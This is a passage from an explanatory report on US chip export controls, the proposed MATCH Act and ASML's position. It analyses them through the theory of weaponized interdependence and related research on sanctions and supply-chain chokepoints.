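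Export restrictions would hurt American chipmaking most, because Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants depend on ASML. They would also hurt ASML, whose American and Taiwanese customers buy far more than its Chinese ones. The EU considered the instrument during the 2025 tariff dispute and again in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but did not use it either time.

### The bill's position on 8 December 2026

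On 12 November three House committee chairs asked for the MATCH Act to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bill's supporters needed.

Five days later, the outcome looked less certain. IO+ reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes before it could pass, which might delay it until 2027. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington for two days of talks. A late removal had a recent precedent. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep another chip bill out of the defence package.

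The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defence bill text dated that evening, has nine divisions. Water projects and forests each have one, but there is none for export controls, so any version of the MATCH Act in the package would have to be in another division, most likely the last, "Other Matters". On 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, and no allied deadline had begun to run.

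## The theory of weaponized interdependence and its fit with chip controls

The MATCH Act would use the American technology in Dutch and Japanese machines as grounds for controlling sales between foreign companies. Political scientists call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* to explain American power over banking and the internet. It fits chipmaking less well because the most important machine is Dutch.

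### How a network gives a state power

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks become more lopsided over time, whereas earlier theorists of interdependence, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected them to become less so. A bank gains most by joining the messaging system that other banks already use, so newcomers strengthen whichever system is ahead. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted faster and safer messages and weren't thinking about foreign policy, but their success left banks with no alternative.

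A hub is useful only to a state with legal or physical authority over it. Most hubs are in the United States and other rich democracies, whose companies led the latest wave of globalisation. The state also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. If it has both, it can use the hub in two ways:

- The **panopticon effect** is the ability to gather information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.
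- The **chokepoint effect** is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records that SWIFT copied to a data centre in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. American agencies also collected vast amounts of data from the internet, but they had little legal power to make technology companies cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman attribute the difference between finance and the internet largely to domestic institutions.

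Farrell and Newman expect that states which share control of the hubs will have to cooperate. They doubt that either the United States or the EU could easily have cut off Iran without the other in 2012. But in 2018 SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks after Washington threatened it with sanctions, even though the EU opposed a new cut-off. ASML is in a similar position, because the Dutch government may be unable to shield it from American pressure.

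### Hirschman and the study of sanctions

Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. A break in trade would have ruined Bulgaria and barely affected Germany. Hirschman called this source of power the "influence effect" and distinguished it from the "supply effect", by which imports make a country militarily stronger.

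Washington uses chip controls to deny China the supply effect of advanced machines, and it uses the influence effect to persuade allies to join. Farrell and Newman add that a state at a hub can block dealings between two other countries. Germany could stop its own trade with Bulgaria, but it could not have blocked trade between Bulgaria and France by controlling a part that both needed.

Hirschman's approach still helps explain how allies respond. In *Geoeconomic Exposure and EU Industrial Policy*, Veselinovič and de Graaff (2026) compared the exports of Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Slovenia and found these economies far more exposed to American markets than to Chinese ones. That gives their governments a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Companies that sell heavily to China, such as ASML, may see their interests differently.

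Research on sanctions deals more directly with why allies cooperate. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin argued that a leading state gains support by working through international institutions and by accepting costs itself, which makes its commitment believable. The Biden administration accepted such costs in October 2022, when it restricted American toolmakers before the allies had agreed to anything. A former official told Dylan that the move was a "bet" to bring the Dutch "to agreement relatively rapidly". But the administration had no suitable institution to work through, and the allies were soon disputing what they had promised.

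Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), explains why threats may work better on friends than on enemies. A government that expects many future conflicts with the state making the threat fears that any concession will weaken it next time. An ally expects fewer conflicts, so it concedes more readily. The Netherlands did widen its controls under American pressure, while China responded with controls of its own. But the Dutch government also shared some American concerns about China, so it is unclear how much of its concessions were due to pressure.

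### One chokepoint or a chain of them

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide chipmaking into four networks: design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. They measure each country's "strength" in a network by adding up its links with all the others:

strength of country *i* = Σ*ⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*

Here *xᵢⱼ* is the value of trade between countries *i* and *j* or, for design, the number of times patents from one cite patents from the other. Beaumier and Cartwright calculate exports and imports separately. The United States dominates design. Japanese companies have filed more chip patents, but inventors abroad cite American patents almost three times as often. But the United States took part in only 13 per cent of world trade in assembled chips in 2019. Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that no state is central in more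 than one of the four networks.

The United States can exert power in a network where it is weak by threatening to deny companies there something from a network where it is strong. Beaumier and Cartwright call this "cross-network weaponization" and illustrate it with Huawei. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the company could still buy Taiwanese and South Korean chips until the foreign direct product rule stopped it in 2020. Huawei's chairman put the cost at up to $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to below fifth.

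Japan had less success when it restricted chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019. It made about 70 per cent of the world's chip-grade hydrogen fluoride and 90 per cent of two other materials, but South Korea found other suppliers and expanded production at home. South Korean chip exports in 2021 were only 1.2 per cent below their 2018 level, though 2021 was a boom year for chips and exports might have grown without the restrictions.

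Trade values are also a poor guide to which supplies a country can replace. Suppose one country exports $10 billion of machines that three others also make, and another exports $2 billion of machines that nobody else can make. The second country holds the chokepoint, even though its exports are worth a fifth as much. The Netherlands supplied only 7 per cent of China's equipment imports in 2019, when it was already blocking exports of EUV machines. Beaumier and Cartwright also attribute the Huawei rule mainly to American strength in chip design, although chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea depended on American machines too.

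Chipmaking is therefore better understood as a chain of chokepoints, which several governments hold.

| Government | What its companies supply | Exports it can stop under its own law | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design software; many etching, deposition and inspection machines | Those of its own firms, and of foreign firms its rules reach | Allied firms can replace some American machines |
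| Netherlands | EUV and most immersion scanners | ASML's | ASML needs American parts |
| Japan | Most coaters and developers; some scanners and etching machines | Tokyo Electron's and Nikon's | American rules can reach these machines too |
| Germany | Lenses and mirrors for ASML's scanners | Zeiss's sales outside the EU | Deliveries to ASML stay inside the EU |
| South Korea | Memory chips, including high-bandwidth memory | Those of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Korean plants | The firms' Chinese plants need American licences |

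A government that controls an irreplaceable machine can block its sale without help from other countries, as the Dutch government can with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. When several countries make a machine, each needs the others to refuse to sell it too. The United States has the widest reach because the production steps that other governments control also use American parts and software.

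Sources disagree on whether the Dutch veto also gives the Netherlands power over Washington. Bond University's *Why Netherlands not Washington or Beijing may shape AI’s future* argues that leverage would shift "overnight" if the Dutch softened their controls or even made them conditional. Dylan's interviews suggest otherwise, since none of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule.

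Dylan concludes that a smaller power has real leverage only if the larger one cannot easily replace what it supplies, would lose more from a break than the smaller one would, and cannot defeat it by escalating. ASML meets the first condition but not the second, because the Netherlands would wreck ASML's business by cutting off American chipmakers. The third is doubtful because Washington could respond with pressure over finance or defence.

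However, Bond University and Dylan have different threats in mind. The Dutch government would lose a great deal by cutting off American customers, but much less by approving more sales of older scanners to China. The MATCH Act's clause on "materially weakened" controls targets the second possibility. Washington could respond by claiming authority over the scanners, but it would then depend on ASML to obey.

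The panopticon effect is weaker in chipmaking than in banking, because no company handles everyone's orders as SWIFT handles payment messages. The US government learns about Chinese fabs from licence applications, company records and intelligence. A ban on servicing equipment in those fabs would use the chokepoint effect but weaken the panopticon effect, because the toolmakers' engineers, who see the fabs from the inside, would have to leave.

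### What should follow, and what has

Farrell and Newman expect states that fear coercion to isolate themselves from the network, reshape it or turn it against the state at the centre. For chips, this suggests that allies will resist, companies will remove American content, and China will develop substitutes and use chokepoints of its own.

Allies have objected to American controls more than they have acted against them. In October 2023 Laurens Dassen, a Dutch party leader, proposed using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument against American restrictions on ASML, according to IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*. Three years later the EU has not used it. Veselinovič and de Graaff cite research by Anderson and Steinberg which found that EU states with large exports to China and investments there were especially worried about Chinese retaliation. American pressure thus unintentionally divided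 the EU, which makes a joint European response harder.

There is little public evidence that allied toolmakers are removing American content, as some American officials feared they would when they held back from applying the foreign direct product rule. Replacing American parts would not end ASML's ties to the United States, because the company also makes EUV machines under a licence that derives from US government research and has major sites in Connecticut and California. Since December 2024, replacing those parts has also done less to keep a machine outside US law, because a single chip made with American tools can bring it under that law.

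Farrell and Newman noted in 2019 that the American ban on supplying ZTE had already made Beijing reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Chinese toolmakers have since gained ground on foreign suppliers in etching and other chipmaking steps, but not in lithography.

The prediction about counter-chokepoints has held up best. China's rare-earth controls helped get the American affiliates rule suspended in 2025. Its halt to Nexperia's exports showed that cheap components can also be a chokepoint. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to Lawfare.

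### Objections and replies

Critics argue that chokepoints weaken with use, because each cut-off gives the target a reason to find another supplier. Farrell and Newman largely agree, describing networks as enduring but changeable and expecting states to leave once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits. How soon they can leave depends on the product. South Korea replaced much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about two years, while China has spent far longer trying to build a competitive immersion scanner. Using controls sparingly might not preserve the chokepoint either, since China was trying to replace foreign machines before the controls began.

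The role of companies is a more serious gap in the theory. In *Digital corporate autonomy* (2025), Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues object that theorists of economic coercion treat firms as extensions of the state. With ASML as one of their two cases, they argue that informal arrangements such as the understanding of January 2023 give companies more room to pursue their own interests. They also cite Chen and Evers, who find that the firms at the centre of a supply chain are the most useful to governments but also the most likely to resist, because they have the most to lose. Germann, Rolf and colleagues propose that German firms' ties to other industries at home encourage them to resist the American chip embargo.

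Farrell and Newman conceded in 2021 that their original theory had treated businesses as "passive transmitters of state policy". A defender of the theory could reply that companies have bargained over the controls but seldom defied them. Bai's *Transmitting Weaponized Interdependence* suggests a way to combine these views. Bai calls Samsung and SK Hynix "exposed chokepoints", because the world depends on their memory chips while their Chinese plants depend on American permission. They practise "exception-seeking compliance", obeying the rules while asking for waivers and licences, which makes American power over them negotiable and reversible. SK Hynix's dealings over Dalian fit this pattern well, although the company did not get everything it wanted.

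The theory is also better at explaining what a state can do than what it will do. Two American choices, for example, do not follow from the shape of the network. The Biden administration did not use the foreign direct product rule on ASML's sales, for the sake of its alliances. A former American official told Dylan that using it would have been very easy, but "we just chose not to". The Trump administration had much the same control over AI chips as its predecessor, but allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful ones to China.

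Farrell and Newman can answer that they set out to explain which states can coerce others, and that their account includes domestic institutions. But if any failure to act counts as a choice, the record of American restraint cannot test the theory. The MATCH Act could provide a better test because it would take much of the decision away from the president without changing the place of American technology in the supply chain. If the Dutch and Japanese governments then accepted controls they had refused for years, the cause would be a change in Washington's willingness to use its power.
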